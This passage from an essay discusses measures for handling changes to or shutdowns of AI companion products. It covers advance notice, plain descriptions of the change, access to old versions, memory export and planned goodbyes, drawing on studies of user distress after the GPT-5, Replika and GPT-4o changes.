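Hollis proposes giving users about 30 days' notice before a substantial change of personality, access to older versions, a way to export their data, and a formal process for ending the relationship. Users also need a plain description of what changed. These measures have different benefits and can cause different problems.

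| Measure | What the user gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to prepare, ask questions or leave | A month of worry if the notice is vague |
| Plain description of the change | Less guessing about what happened | The developer may not know everything that changed |
| Access to the old version | A gradual transition | Old faults remain, and the loss may only come later |
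| Export of memories | A record to keep or use elsewhere | Repeated attempts to rebuild the character |
| Planned goodbye | A clear ending | A scripted farewell may contain more false claims of feeling |

De Freitas and colleagues found that negative posts rose by 13 percentage points after the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI had publicised in advance, and by 25 after an abrupt change to Replika. Replika's larger rise could easily be due to something other than the lack of notice, because the company sells intimate relationships and had removed a sexual feature. The ChatGPT result does show that publicity before a launch doesn't prevent distress, though advertising a new model doesn't warn users that a familiar one will disappear.

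For someone who finds uncertainty hard, the content of a notice may matter more than its length. "We're making your assistant even better" gives them nothing to prepare for. A more useful notice would be: "On 1 March, we will replace the model behind this assistant. Its replies will be shorter, and it will no longer role-play romance. Your saved notes will stay. You may notice other differences that we haven't found." The last sentence is necessary because training can shift traits by accident. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe repeated repair attempts, which suggest that a clear explanation is worthwhile but don't show that it would have stopped them.

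OpenAI showed by restoring GPT-4o that a company can offer an old version for a while, but the extra months may not have made the final loss easier. Some users may have spent them trying the new model, and others hoping that another protest would save the old one. A company that offers an old version should therefore announce an end date from the start. It should also still correct dangerous faults in that version.

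The evidence on exporting memories is discouraging for people who want the character back. Andrea's saved conversations didn't restore Xander. One user in the Reddit study kept archives of conversations and letters and repeatedly reloaded them, knowing the companion would "glitch, and die again". Another managed to "partially" recreate a companion on Google's Gemini. Export is still useful for practical information, such as a morning routine or an explanation of sensory needs that took weeks to word. A developer could offer that information as a separate file, so a user can take it to another assistant without three years of intimate messages.

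Some indirect evidence supports planned goodbyes. People who chose to end the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure than those who lost a companion to an update. One user, who said a companion had given them the confidence to come out as transgender, left to live more of their life offline. Another set strict rules, including no "one last message", and relied on support from other people. But people who leave by choice may already have been ready to go, so a company can't expect the same result by announcing an ending and calling it the user's decision.

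Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed screens for such endings. They made the companion a cloud because people know that clouds don't last. In one screen, the app detects that the user has contacted a friend despite social anxiety and invites them to consider ending the relationship. In another, the companion proposes the ending itself and tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". Other screens review the user's achievements or describe the companion as meaningful but not real.

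The designs are illustrations for developers to discuss, and the researchers did not test them. Some details could mislead or confuse a literal reader. A user who contacts a friend and is then invited to end the relationship may conclude that making friends means losing the companion. The cloud's farewell also needs interpretation. A clearer version would be "This is our last conversation. The service closes at 6 p.m. today, and I can't reply after that." The assistant can then ask whether the user wants to save anything or choose someone to talk to that evening.

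A company can't provide any of this after its servers shut down. It would need to prepare the export tool and the final messages while it still had money, and set aside enough to run the service through the notice period. It could also tell buyers before the sale what will stop working if it closes, so that parents can decide whether to buy the robot.
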